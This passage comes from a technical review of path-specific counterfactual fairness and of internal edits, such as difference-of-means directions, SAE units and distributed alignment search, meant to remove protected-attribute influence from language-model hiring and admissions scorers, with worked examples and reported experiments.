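3. Predict again, using the corrected rating, g = 0 and the applicant's actual experience.

The corrected rating adds 3 points, and the applicant still gets credit for a better rating than most. If the rating also affected a legitimate downstream variable, such as years of experience, step 2 would recompute that variable from the corrected rating but keep the variable's own permitted dependence on group.

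The first step relies on having the right equation. Chiappa and Gillam show that if the real process contains a term missing from the equation, that term ends up in the inferred factor. The factor then depends on group, so the "corrected" value still contains the unfair influence. They address this by adding a hidden variable to the model and penalising any difference in its distribution between groups.

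They tested this on US census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 and forbidding the direct path from sex and every path through marital status. Accuracy was about 83% without correction and 79–80% with it after moderate training, compared with 72% for the averaging approach of Nabi and Shpitser. With more training, the corrected model's accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a dummy classifier, so the result depends heavily on when training stops.

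Chikahara and colleagues add that the individual guarantee holds only if the unobserved factors enter by simple addition, as U and V do here. They propose limiting the probability that a person's decision changes at all along the forbidden paths. Data do not reveal this probability, but it is at most

2 × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

where p is the selection rate at the baseline and q is the rate after the change along forbidden paths. The bound avoids assumptions about the form of the equations, but it is loose. If both rates are 30%, it permits up to 84% of decisions to change, and it approaches zero only when nearly everyone gets the same decision. Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too severe, though in their experiments accuracy was comparable to that of the method it was meant to improve on.

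Every correction of this kind also needs a baseline. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) objects that the choice of baseline is arbitrary and can reduce accuracy. With group 1 as the baseline in the hiring example, everyone would receive the 8-point penalty. The ranking would be the same as with group 0, but fewer applicants would pass a fixed cutoff. When Chiappa and Gillam added bias against women and in favour of men to the Berkeley data, they judged neither sex a suitable baseline and averaged over both.

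### When data cannot determine the effect

An effect is identifiable if the available data and the causal graph determine its value. Hidden common causes can prevent this, as at Berkeley. Nested counterfactuals are harder still, because Y(1, M(0)) combines the score from a world where the attribute is 1 with the experience from a world where it is 0. Pearl notes that a researcher would have to test the same people twice to observe it, once under each value of the attribute. Analysts usually assume that, given the recorded background variables, a person's experience in one world is independent of how a scorer would respond to that person in the other. The mediation formula depends on this assumption.

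Statements about one person require stronger assumptions. Loftus and colleagues show that two sets of structural equations can predict the same result for every experiment but give different answers about what would have happened to a particular individual.

Some path-specific effects cannot be measured even with perfect experiments. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives an example in which AZT, an AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also leads doctors to give antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose a researcher wants the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotic use held at the level it would have had without AZT. The calculation needs each patient's pneumonia status both with AZT, for the direct path to survival, and without AZT, for the path through antibiotics. No experiment can show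 both for the same patient. The effect with painkiller use held at its level without AZT can be measured, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the calculation needs only one value of each patient's headache status.

Statisticians call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness. The attribute affects it, and it affects the outcome along both a path the analyst includes and one the analyst blocks, so it has to take different values on the two paths. Avin and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, a path-specific effect cannot be identified from experiments exactly when this structure is present.

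Education could play this role in hiring. An employer may accept the path from group through education to the score, but forbid the path that also runs from education through home address, which the model uses as a proxy for race. Education must then take its group 0 value on one path and its group 1 value on the other. The "backward closed" condition of Okanović and colleagues, described earlier, prevents this conflict by permitting every path that leaves such a variable.

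Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing variables, calculating bounds, or limiting a larger effect that is identifiable and includes the forbidden paths. The last option works only if the extra paths do not cancel the forbidden ones. If a name lowers an applicant's score by 8 points through a forbidden path and raises it by 8 through an extra path, the combined effect is zero but the penalty remains. They reject deleting arrows until the effect becomes identifiable, calling it "redefining success".

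Images and long texts also raise a practical problem, because the usual formulas need probabilities for inputs with thousands of dimensions. Tian, He and colleagues (2024) report in *SPARC* that earlier methods for path-specific counterfactual fairness had been tested only on tabular data. They train a system to mask chest X-rays so that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the masked image no longer reveals the protected attribute. They prove that the direct effect is zero if the masking succeeds completely.

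Their approach treats any influence that passes through the recorded diagnosis as legitimate. That may be reasonable in radiology if the diagnoses are accurate, but it would be a poor choice for hiring records that reflect past discrimination. Oneto and Chiappa similarly object that a model could satisfy equalised odds, which compares groups among people with the same recorded outcome, by perfectly copying biased past decisions.

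### When the decision-maker is a model

Testing the same person under two conditions is difficult, but a researcher can run the same résumé through a model twice. To find Y(1, M(0)) for a group 0 applicant, the researcher puts a group 1 name on the résumé, leaves the experience unchanged and records the new score. If the model's output varies between runs, the researcher can average the scores from repeated runs. Nabi and Shpitser used name-swapping studies of human employers to motivate their definition. Unlike a model with no memory of the first run, an employer may notice that the two résumés are the same.

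This fits an approach to mediation that replaces the nested counterfactual with a treatment whose parts researchers can vary separately. Smoking, for instance, delivers both nicotine and smoke, while a nicotine patch delivers only nicotine. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that such splits make questions about mediation testable in future trials, and that the answers remain closely tied to those from nested counterfactuals unless there is a recanting witness. A résumé is already split this way, because researchers can change the name without changing the work history.

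A researcher can rewrite inputs to test how the model responds to any combination of values, including combinations that no real applicant has. In the education example, the researcher can pair any degree with any address. But like matched-pair audits, these tests cannot show what address or work history a person would have had in another group. Determining that requires a causal model of the world.

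A researcher can find the path-specific fair score of 60 from the model's response to the name alone, provided that experience is legitimate. Finding the counterfactually fair score of 70 also requires assuming that this applicant would have had exactly two more years of experience in group 0, which no test of the model can establish.

### The cost of meeting the criterion

A criterion that researchers can measure may still lead to bad decisions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that policies satisfying path-specific fairness are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer.

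Their main example is a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and scores. The decision-makers all want more graduates but differ in how much they value admitting members of an underrepresented group. The forbidden path runs from race through opportunities to test scores. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that met this criterion admitted everyone with the same probability, regardless of preparation. Other policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

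Some applicant has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance of that applicant's possible counterparts in the other group, who may have any test score. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group has that same chance. Applying the requirement to them shows that everyone in the first group has it too, so admission is a lottery.

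The argument assumes that changing race could turn any test score into any other. If changing race shifted every score by a fixed amount, the college could use a separate cutoff for each group instead of a lottery. The hiring example has a fixed shift, since group changes experience by exactly two years. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such shifts unrealistic, and they are probably right about experience.

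The lottery result also depends on which path is forbidden. If an employer forbids only the path through the name, the criterion requires equal treatment of applicants with equal experience, but the employer can still prefer those with more. If experience predicted performance equally well in both groups, hiring the most experienced applicants would also maximise expected performance. The general theorem covers "almost every" distribution of applicants, so it allows exceptions where an equality like this holds exactly. In practice the equality would rarely be exact, so some loss of expected performance is likely.

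The theorem compares policies by their results, but many people who object to penalising a name would object even if the penalty improved results. They can accept the mathematics and still prefer worse results if applicants are treated properly. The better alternatives also raise a legal problem. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the efficient policies in their setting use a cutoff for each group, and these cutoffs generally differ. In American hiring, race-specific cutoffs would carry the same legal risk as the group-specific bonus discussed earlier.

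## Matching paths in the world to paths in the network

A fairness graph describes people and institutions. In the Berkeley graph, for example, the arrow from sex to department choice stands for years of schooling and social pressure. An edit to a language model, however, changes a computation on text. Before claiming the edit blocks a path in the fairness graph, a researcher has to show which part of the computation corresponds to that path.

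For a résumé scorer, the whole chain has two stages:

person's group → words on the résumé → score

The first stage takes place in the world. Yu and colleagues know this stage exactly for their résumés because they generated them from synthetic profiles. They drew first names based on gender and age, surnames based on race, and years of experience from survey data, then converted each profile to text by fixed rules. Nobody knows the first stage this precisely for real résumés. The second stage takes place in the network and is the only one an internal edit can change.

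*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) points out that generative models usually receive text or images instead of the variables in a causal graph. A person's race can therefore affect a text model's score only through words. If an analyst counted every word on the résumé as a mediator, the direct effect of race would always be zero, even if the model penalized certain names. The direct effect in the hiring example was −8 only because the analysis counted experience, but not the name, as a mediator.

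Some arrows are also reversed in the network. In the world, sex affects education, which affects salary. But a language model can infer causes from their effects. Okanović and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that gives an applicant's age, degree, job status and salary and asks for the applicant's sex. A model scoring applicants might infer sex without being asked, for instance by treating a career in nursing as evidence that the applicant is a woman. The career is then an effect of sex in the fairness graph but a cause of the inferred sex in the network.

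A model can also fill in what a résumé leaves out. Plečko distinguishes the mechanisms that operate in the world from those a model puts in their place. An ordinary prediction model replaces only the last mechanism, which produces the decision, and takes people's qualifications as given. A generative model also has its own beliefs about how qualifications depend on group. If a résumé doesn't mention leadership, the model might guess it from the name:

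name → guessed leadership → score

The mediator on this path is the model's guess about leadership experience, not something the applicant did, although the path resembles one through a legitimate mediator. An employer who allows leadership experience to influence the decision has not thereby allowed the model's guess to influence it.

### Four routes from the text to the score

Inside the network, a protected attribute can affect the score by four routes. Fixing the inferred-attribute feature at one value blocks some of them:

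| Route | Example | Does the edit block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Words → inferred group → score | The model infers group 1 from a name and lowers the score | Yes, if it covers every copy of the inference |
| Proxy → score | A dialect lowers the score without any inference about group | No |
| Inferred group → value of a qualification → score | A year of experience counts for less in group 1 | Yes, if it comes before the model combines the two |
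| Qualification → score | More experience raises the score | No |

Models can infer an applicant's group from a résumé. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from 504 résumé versions that contained names, affiliations and, for some groups, a language. The models gave the intended answer for 98.5–100% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but for only 48% of the Native American and 8% of the White ones. Most of the other answers were "cannot tell". This could complicate an edit that uses White as the baseline, since a model may represent a White applicant as someone of unknown race.

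A model may also infer something about a user without stating it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) looks for such inferences with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes predict a user's demographic group from introductions that may or may not state it. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of what models infer from users' questions, notes that inferred attributes can affect the tone and content of a reply.

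A probe that can read a scorer's guess about race doesn't show that the guess affects the score. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) separate three claims: that a probe can read some information from the activations, that changing the activations changes the output, and that the model actually used that information to decide. They establish the first two for the models they study, but not the third. If a scorer infers race but doesn't use it, there is no effect along this path for the edit to remove.

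A proxy can also affect a model's output without the model inferring anyone's race. During training, the model may have learned to associate a dialect or an address directly with poor work. The clearest evidence concerns African American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models associated the dialect with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named the race, the associations were more favourable. Training on human feedback widened the difference.

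If dialect and explicit mentions of race both worked entirely through one inferred-race feature, they should push the output in the same direction. The opposite results suggest that dialect affects the output through a separate path, although the model might also have learned to respond differently when someone mentions race openly. Either way, an edit based on explicit mentions of race could miss the prejudice against the dialect.

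Researchers can edit the dialect route. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that steering reduced one measure of preference for standard English by 7% to 21% across six models, so most of the preference remained. A small difference in activations also doesn't guarantee a small effect on accuracy. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that, among several meaning-preserving rewrites, rewriting text in African American English changed the final-layer activations least but reduced the models' accuracy most.

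Names, too, can affect the score without going through the inferred-race feature, because they also convey education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note. For example, a model may lower the score because it infers a modest background from a first name. An employer who labels the name as a proxy forbids this path as well, but editing the race feature does not block it.

The same experiments show how hard it can be to assign wording to a path. Besides names and pronouns, the male and female versions differed in descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager". In a separate test, the male-coded descriptions raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and prompt. Names, honorifics and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A model might treat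 "people manager" as a sign that the applicant is a woman, or it might associate technical leads with higher pay. Rewriting the résumé can't distinguish these explanations, but an internal edit could help. If the descriptions had the same effect when the inferred-sex feature was held constant, that effect would probably not depend on the feature.

The inferred group can also change what a qualification is worth. Suppose the score in the hiring example were

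score = 40 + 5 × experience − 8g − g × experience

A year of experience is now worth 5 points in group 0 and 4 in group 1. Setting g to 0 for everyone removes both the fixed penalty and the discount on experience. But if an early layer has computed a discounted value for experience and stored it elsewhere, changing g in a later layer won't remove that discount.

The choice of baseline can also change the ranking here, which it did not do in the original additive example. Suppose a degree adds 9 points in either group, and the employer is choosing between one applicant with a degree and another with two more years of experience but no degree. With g set to 0 for everyone, the two years are worth 10 points and the second applicant ranks higher. With g set to 1, they are worth 8 points and the first applicant ranks higher.

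It is unclear how common such interactions are. Wang and colleagues found extra credit for the work experience of female and Black candidates, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a benchmark of real anonymised résumés in which gender bias stayed about the same when researchers changed the résumés' content.

Finally, a qualification can raise the score on its own. Fixing the inferred-attribute feature does not block this path, which is appropriate if the employer considers the qualification legitimate. An employer who wants to compensate for past discrimination in access to experience needs a different remedy, because the résumé shows how many years of experience an applicant has but not why.

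Education is a difficult case because, as with a university's name, some of its influence may be legitimate and some not. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested 12 models and found that recent ones had less explicit bias by gender and race, but bias related to educational background persisted. Editing inferred race would probably remove little of education's influence, legitimate or not.

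### Two meanings of "direct" and "indirect"

Researchers who study fairness and researchers who study networks both took these words from Pearl, and they use the same formulas. They apply them to different graphs:

| | Fairness graph | Network graph |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A person's group | Words in the input |
| Typical mediator | Years of experience | A neuron, attention head or layer |
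| Direct effect | Influence that bypasses experience | Influence that bypasses the chosen component |
| Indirect effect | Influence through experience | Influence through the chosen component |

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the network version in a study of gender bias in GPT-2 and other early language models. In one example, the prompt was "The nurse said that", and the ratio of the model's probability for "he" as the next word to its probability for "she" was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13, more than 90 times as high.

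To find how much of this change passed through a particular neuron, they ran two further tests:

- For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had for "nurse".
- For the indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it had for "man".

In the small version of GPT-2, on a different set of sentences, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads (the parts that move information between token positions) had as much effect as changing all of them. The division into direct and indirect effects depends on which components the researcher selects as the mediator. If the mediator is every neuron, the direct effect is zero by definition, because nothing bypasses it.

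The match between paths also depends on the change in wording. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the occupation as well as changing the gender. Occupation would usually be a mediator in a fairness graph, so a large effect in this experiment does not correspond to a direct effect of sex on a decision. Vig and colleagues did not need that correspondence because they were studying how models associate gender with words. They suggested path-specific effects for later work.

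A more recent result from Mukherjee and Sitaram is easy to misread for the same reason. They studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. These judges can favour an answer because of its length or position. Across 41 judges, 82% of the biased effect (confidence interval 81% to 84%) was indirect, meaning that it passed through later components before reaching the output. Feed-forward blocks, which process each token position separately, contributed more than attention.

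The 82% figure does not measure legitimacy. An answer's position has no bearing on its quality, so position bias is unjustified however many steps it takes to reach the verdict. Nor could an employer defend a name penalty because most of it passed through intermediate steps in the network. In the hiring example, the penalty for an inferred group is direct in the fairness graph because it bypasses experience, but in a real network it might pass through dozens of layers.

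In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use "direct path" in a third sense, for the route from a token's initial vector straight to the output, skipping every layer. This route exists because each layer adds its result to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. They show that a simplified network with two layers, each with one attention head, has four paths: one that skips both heads, one through each head alone, and one through both. Each further layer of this kind doubles the number, so 40 layers would give more than a trillion. Nobody could label that many paths as legitimate or illegitimate one by one. Editing a feature is attractive because many of these paths may pass through the same inference about group.

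### A unit that carries both training and group

Even a feature that all the forbidden influence passes through may carry permitted influence too. Suppose a network has a unit

h = t − g

where t is the applicant's relevant training and g is the inferred group, and suppose the score is 4h. Three applicants, Ann, Bea and Cleo, show what two different edits do:

| Applicant | Training (t) | Group (g) | h | Original score | Score with h set to 0 | Score with h from a matched input |
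|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Bea | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Ann and Bea have the same training, but Bea scores 4 points lower because of her inferred group. Setting h to 0, or to any other constant, gives them equal scores, so the edit would pass a test that only compared matched pairs. But it also gives Cleo the same score, although she has much less training.

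The last column shows each applicant's score when h is replaced with the value it takes when the model reads a matched résumé that signals group 0. For Bea, h becomes 3 and her score rises to 12. Ann and Cleo already have g = 0, so their scores stay the same. This is the path-specific fair result if training is legitimate and the inferred group is not.

The replacement requires a matched input that changes g and leaves t unchanged. A different first name might do this. But if the model infers Bea's group from her university, changing the university may also change the training the model infers. Suppose the substitute has g = 0 but t = 2. Then h is still 2 and Bea's score is still 8, so there would seem to be no penalty to remove.

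When a suitable matched résumé exists, the internal edit is unnecessary in this example, because the employer could score the matched résumé and get the same 12, 12 and 4. An internal edit is more useful when one phrase signals both things and the network represents them separately. The university's name is then like the recanting witness in a causal graph, because it has to keep its real value on the path to t and take a different value on the path to g. No rewritten résumé can do both, but a researcher could do it inside the network by taking g from a run with the substitute university and t from the original run, as long as the edit comes before t and g merge in h.

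A mixed unit like h can be hard to recognize. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes several checks on directions found from pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept. In this example, changing the name always changes h by exactly 1, so the direction would look simple, stable across samples and perfectly aligned with group. It would also pass a check for changes in training within each pair, because the pairs hold training constant. A second set of pairs that differ only in training would reveal the problem, because they would produce the same direction. Sood allows that a model may have no clean direction for a concept, in which case the researcher should not claim to have isolated it.

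### When an internal edit equals a path-specific intervention

Suppose the network's score has the form

score = F(q, r, g)

where q is what it computes from the applicant's qualifications, r is the influence of proxies that bypasses the inferred group, and g is the inferred-attribute feature. If the employer permits q and forbids the rest, the fair score is F(q, r₀, g₀). The subscript 0 marks the values that r and g would take if this applicant's résumé carried the baseline group's signals and the same qualifications. Editing only the inferred-attribute feature gives F(q, r, g₀).

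The two are certain to agree for every applicant if four conditions hold:

1. The edit covers all the forbidden influence inside the network. Either r has no effect on the score, or the researcher edits it too. The edit also has to reach every copy of g before the model combines it with anything else.
2. The edit preserves the permitted influence. Either the edited feature carries no information about qualifications, or the replacement value keeps that information, as the matched value of h does.
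3. The replacement is the value the feature would take for this applicant at the baseline. Zero may not be that value. It may not even be a value that later layers encounter in normal use, in which case they could respond unpredictably.
4. No forbidden path has already affected the qualifications on the résumé.

Without these conditions, the scores could still agree because errors happened to cancel, but there would be no reason to expect the same for the next applicant. The agreement would also apply only to the model, the feature and the kinds of text that the researcher studied. For example, a direction learned from pairs of names might not capture what the same model infers from dialect. Sood describes the effect of such an edit as local and dependent on the representation, and distinguishes it from the effect of the human concept in the world.

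Experiments on the network can provide evidence about the first three conditions, but the fourth concerns the world outside it. In the earlier example of a manager who underrated group 1, setting g to 0 removes any penalty the model adds, but the applicant still loses 3 points because of the manager's rating. A researcher could correct the rating inside the network, but would need evidence about managers to determine the size of the correction.

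## Finding the features that carry a protected attribute

A researcher has to find the inferred-attribute feature before editing it. The model computes a few thousand numbers at every layer and token position, and nothing indicates which part of them represents the group.

### Difference of means

The simplest method subtracts one average activation from another. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used it on mortgage applications. They built 1,500 pairs that shared the same income, credit score, loan and location, and gave one applicant in each pair a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. They ran every application through Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, and recorded the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. The race direction at layer l is

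μˡ = (1/N) × Σᵢ (hˡ for the Black name in pair i − hˡ for the White name in pair i)

where N is the number of pairs and hˡ is the activation.

Matching keeps differences such as experience out of the direction. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates, years of experience and inferred group. Group 1 in the hiring example averages two years less experience, so with unmatched résumés the difference between the groups would be (−2, 1), and an edit along that direction would also change experience. With matched pairs, the difference would be (0, 1). But matching only removes what the researcher holds fixed, so the direction will still include anything else that the names suggest.

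To check that the direction reflected more than a change of name, Tripathy and Buckmann paired two White names or two Black names, and the difference was much smaller. The model had a clear race direction even though its decisions hardly depended on the name. It approved 27.3% of the applicants with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names.

A plain average also gives a weak example of a concept as much weight as a strong one. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, asked eight models which gender a sentence described, and gave each sentence a score:

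s = P(female word) − P(male word)

They subtracted the average activation for neutral sentences from each activation and weighted the result by this score. An activation's position along the resulting direction correlated with s more strongly than its position along the difference-of-means direction in six of the models, and about equally in the other two. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

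### Choosing SAE units

An SAE gives the researcher a list of candidate units, often tens of thousands per layer. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, chose among them in two ways. They asked Gemma 2 9B to match names and professions to race and gender labels, then ranked the units:

- **By correlation.** They computed the Pearson correlation between each unit's activation and a 0/1 label for the group.
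- **By attribution.** They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's answer:

effect = log P(answer) − log P(answer with the unit set to 0)

Measuring each unit's effect on the output exactly would take a separate run for every unit. The researchers instead estimated it from gradients, which show how much the output would change if a unit changed slightly. They averaged the gradients at several points between zero and the unit's actual value.

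The units with the highest attribution responded mostly to formal or technical language rather than to explicit mentions of race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats such language as a sign of competence and associates competence with particular groups. Removing units chosen by attribution also affected bias differently from removing units chosen by correlation.

### Why a feature that detects an attribute may not be the one that uses it

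Suppose a model stores the inferred group twice, as g₁ and g₂, and computes

score = 40 + 5 × experience − 8g₂

g₁ equals g₂ on every résumé, so both have the same correlation with the group and with the score. But setting g₂ to 0 removes the penalty, while setting g₁ to 0 has no effect. Observing more ordinary résumés would never reveal this difference.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an edit moves activations in a direction they do not naturally vary in, records of activations and outputs generally cannot determine the edit's effect, or even whether it is positive or negative. Gradients can determine the effect, at least for small edits.

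The experiments covered general knowledge, word tasks and arithmetic. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", one statistical method ranked 39 SAE units by importance. Removing the top-ranked unit barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. Across four models, in cases where removing a unit had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe read only the last token and often predicted no change, which counted as an error.

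*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a similar distinction between input features, which respond to a concept in the text, and output features, which change what the model writes. Input features steered poorly even when they looked relevant. How often features look relevant but have no effect may depend on the quality of the SAE. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), up to 77% of the features matched by correlation had no causal effect in a degraded SAE, compared with 9% in an excellent one.

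Attribution alone is not enough for a fairness edit either, because a legitimate qualification can have a large effect on the score. The researcher needs units that respond to the group signal and also affect the score. In the example, matched pairs with different names give:

| Unit | Change when the name changes | Effect of one unit on the score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0 | 5 | 0 |
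| g₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g₂ | 1 | −8 | −8 |

Correlation with the group would select g₁ and g₂, attribution would select experience and g₂, and the product would select only g₂. In a real network, this calculation is approximate because effects are not linear.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a feature by using the effect of editing it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* for networks that represent a variable across several neurons.

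The problem appears in a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Each of its two hidden neurons contains a mixture of the two inputs, as if someone had rotated the axes by 20 degrees. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and a researcher tries to change only the first input to 1 by copying in the first neuron's value from a run where both inputs are 1. The answer should become "true", but it stays "false" because the neuron holds only part of the first input. If the researcher rotates the axes back before copying, each coordinate holds exactly one input and the swap works.

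DAS learns a suitable rotation by gradient descent. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, applied it to race. They take a target applicant and a source applicant and replace the target's activation with

h′ = P⊥h(target) + Ph(source)

P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the proposed race subspace, and P⊥ keeps everything else. With the two coordinates from before, experience and group, a target of (6, 0) and a source of (4, 1) would give (6, 1).

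To train the subspace, they also run the model on a prompt that combines the target's qualifications with the source's name. The answer to this prompt is the correct one, and training adjusts the subspace until the edited activation produces the same answer as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the two answers agree:

accuracy = (pairs where the edit and the name change give the same answer) / (all pairs)

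This training target is close to the fairness criterion, since it is the decision the model would make if the name changed and the qualifications stayed the same. However, changing the name can change more than race. In one of Nguyen and Tan's examples, the target is Gustavo and the source is Mei, who may also differ in gender. The "race subspace" can therefore include anything in a name that affects the decision, which an employer who forbids all influence of names may welcome.

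### Nguyen and Tan's experiments

Nguyen and Tan tested two small models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, on invented applicants. In the admissions task, the prompt gave a name, one of 20 universities, a grade average, the number of campus clubs and the number of strong recommendation letters. In the hiring task, it gave a name, one of 40 jobs, years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. The model answered yes or no. The researchers used 100 names for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White), and they drew the qualifications independently of the name.

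Both models were biased. Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, and LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than White applicants.

Their main measure, BiasScore, compares a model's four decisions on each profile, where the qualifications stay the same but the name comes from a different group each time. It is 100 times the standard deviation of these decisions (yes = 1, no = 0), averaged over profiles. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree, about 43 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's score of 13.5 in admissions therefore means the name changed the decision for 27–31% of profiles.

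They first tried six instructions against bias, and none worked. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its BiasScore in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Several other instructions made it reject nearly everyone, and most made LLaMA accept nearly everyone. A model that does either gets a BiasScore near zero but is useless for choosing applicants. Larger or newer models may follow these instructions better.

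DAS was more successful, and its best subspaces had interchange intervention accuracies of 74–85%, compared with about 50% by chance. Accuracy was highest at the last token of the prompt, where Gemma reached 85% in admissions (layer 10) and 84% in hiring (layer 12). Accuracy at the last token of the name reached only 66%, perhaps partly because that token's position varies with the length of the name.

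They then replaced each applicant's values in the race subspace with the average over all races, which is a symmetric edit:

| Model and task | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5 points |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2 points |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | +1 point |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | −13 points |

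Averaging reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%. In admissions, the gap between the highest and lowest group rates fell from 12 points to 5, although White applicants went from the highest rate to the lowest. The remaining BiasScore means the name still changed about one decision in eight.

LLaMA's results were much worse. In admissions, averaging reversed the order of the groups, so White applicants did best and Asian applicants worst. In hiring, the acceptance rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%, while the rate for White applicants rose from 50% to 85%. Nguyen and Tan attribute these results to LLaMA's weaker representation of race, as shown by its lower interchange accuracy. But a subspace that reproduced name changes in about three-quarters of cases still made hiring bias worse, so interchange accuracy does not guarantee that averaging will be fair.

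### What else the subspace may hold

The subspaces were large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072. The average activations of four groups can differ along at most three dimensions, so subspaces this large can hold much besides race. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces removed bias better but required more training examples, and they chose the sizes that gave the best results. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns the number of dimensions.

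On average, a random 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's activations contains about a quarter of the squared length of any given direction, including any that carries grades. When Nguyen and Tan removed such a subspace, Gemma rejected everyone in both tasks. Removing the learned race subspace worked well in admissions, but in hiring Gemma again rejected everyone. Either the hiring subspace contained information Gemma needed, or removing it produced activations that later layers could not handle.

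Averaging is less disruptive because it leaves typical values in place, but it would still erase any information the subspace held about differences in qualifications. A measure that compares only equally qualified applicants, such as BiasScore, cannot detect this, as in the example of Ann, Bea and Cleo, and the average acceptance rate might not change. A researcher would have to check whether acceptance still rises with grades and experience after the edit.

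The training method offers some protection against a subspace that also copies qualifications, because the source and target usually have different ones. In one example, the target, Gustavo, has strong grades, the source, Mei, has weak ones, and the correct answer changes from no to yes. A subspace that also copied Mei's grades would probably keep the answer at no, so training would penalise it. In another example, the target, Scott, also has strong grades and the source, Deandre, has weak ones, but the correct answer changes from yes to no, so copying Deandre's grades would help produce the right answer.

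The subspace might also store names instead of race. Geiger and colleagues found something similar in a network that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent this relation with 100% accuracy, but its contents were the identities of the two words. A subspace that recorded whether the applicant was called Scott or Deandre could likewise pass the swap test without representing race itself.

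Even a perfect swap can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which an edit works through a pathway the model does not normally use. To see how, give the hiring model three units:

- a equals the inferred group, but nothing reads it.
- b is always 0, but would lower the score by 16 points if it rose to 1.
- c equals the inferred group and lowers the score by 8 points, which is the real penalty.

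One direction raises a and b equally. Copying a group 1 applicant's value along this direction into a group 0 applicant's run raises both a and b by 0.5. The change in b lowers the score by 8 points, just as changing the name would. Copying the other way gives a group 1 applicant 8 extra points, which cancel the penalty. The scores look fair, but c is still active. If a different prompt stopped c from affecting the score, the same edit would give group 1 applicants an 8-point bonus.

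One way to check for a misleading direction is to compare the effect of the subspace edit with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment in which editing a misleading direction changed a measure of the model's answer by 46.7%, while replacing the component's entire output changed it by only 8%. In a fairness test, the source and target should have the same qualifications, so that replacing the whole activation does not also change the qualifications. Some researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful, but the effects are less useful as evidence that an edit blocks a particular path.

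### Moving the subspace to other prompts

Nguyen and Tan also took the subspace they had fitted to Gemma's admissions task and averaged over it in three other settings:

| New setting | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Change in acceptance rate | Best comparison edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring task | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points | Removing a random subspace: 4.0, +6 points |
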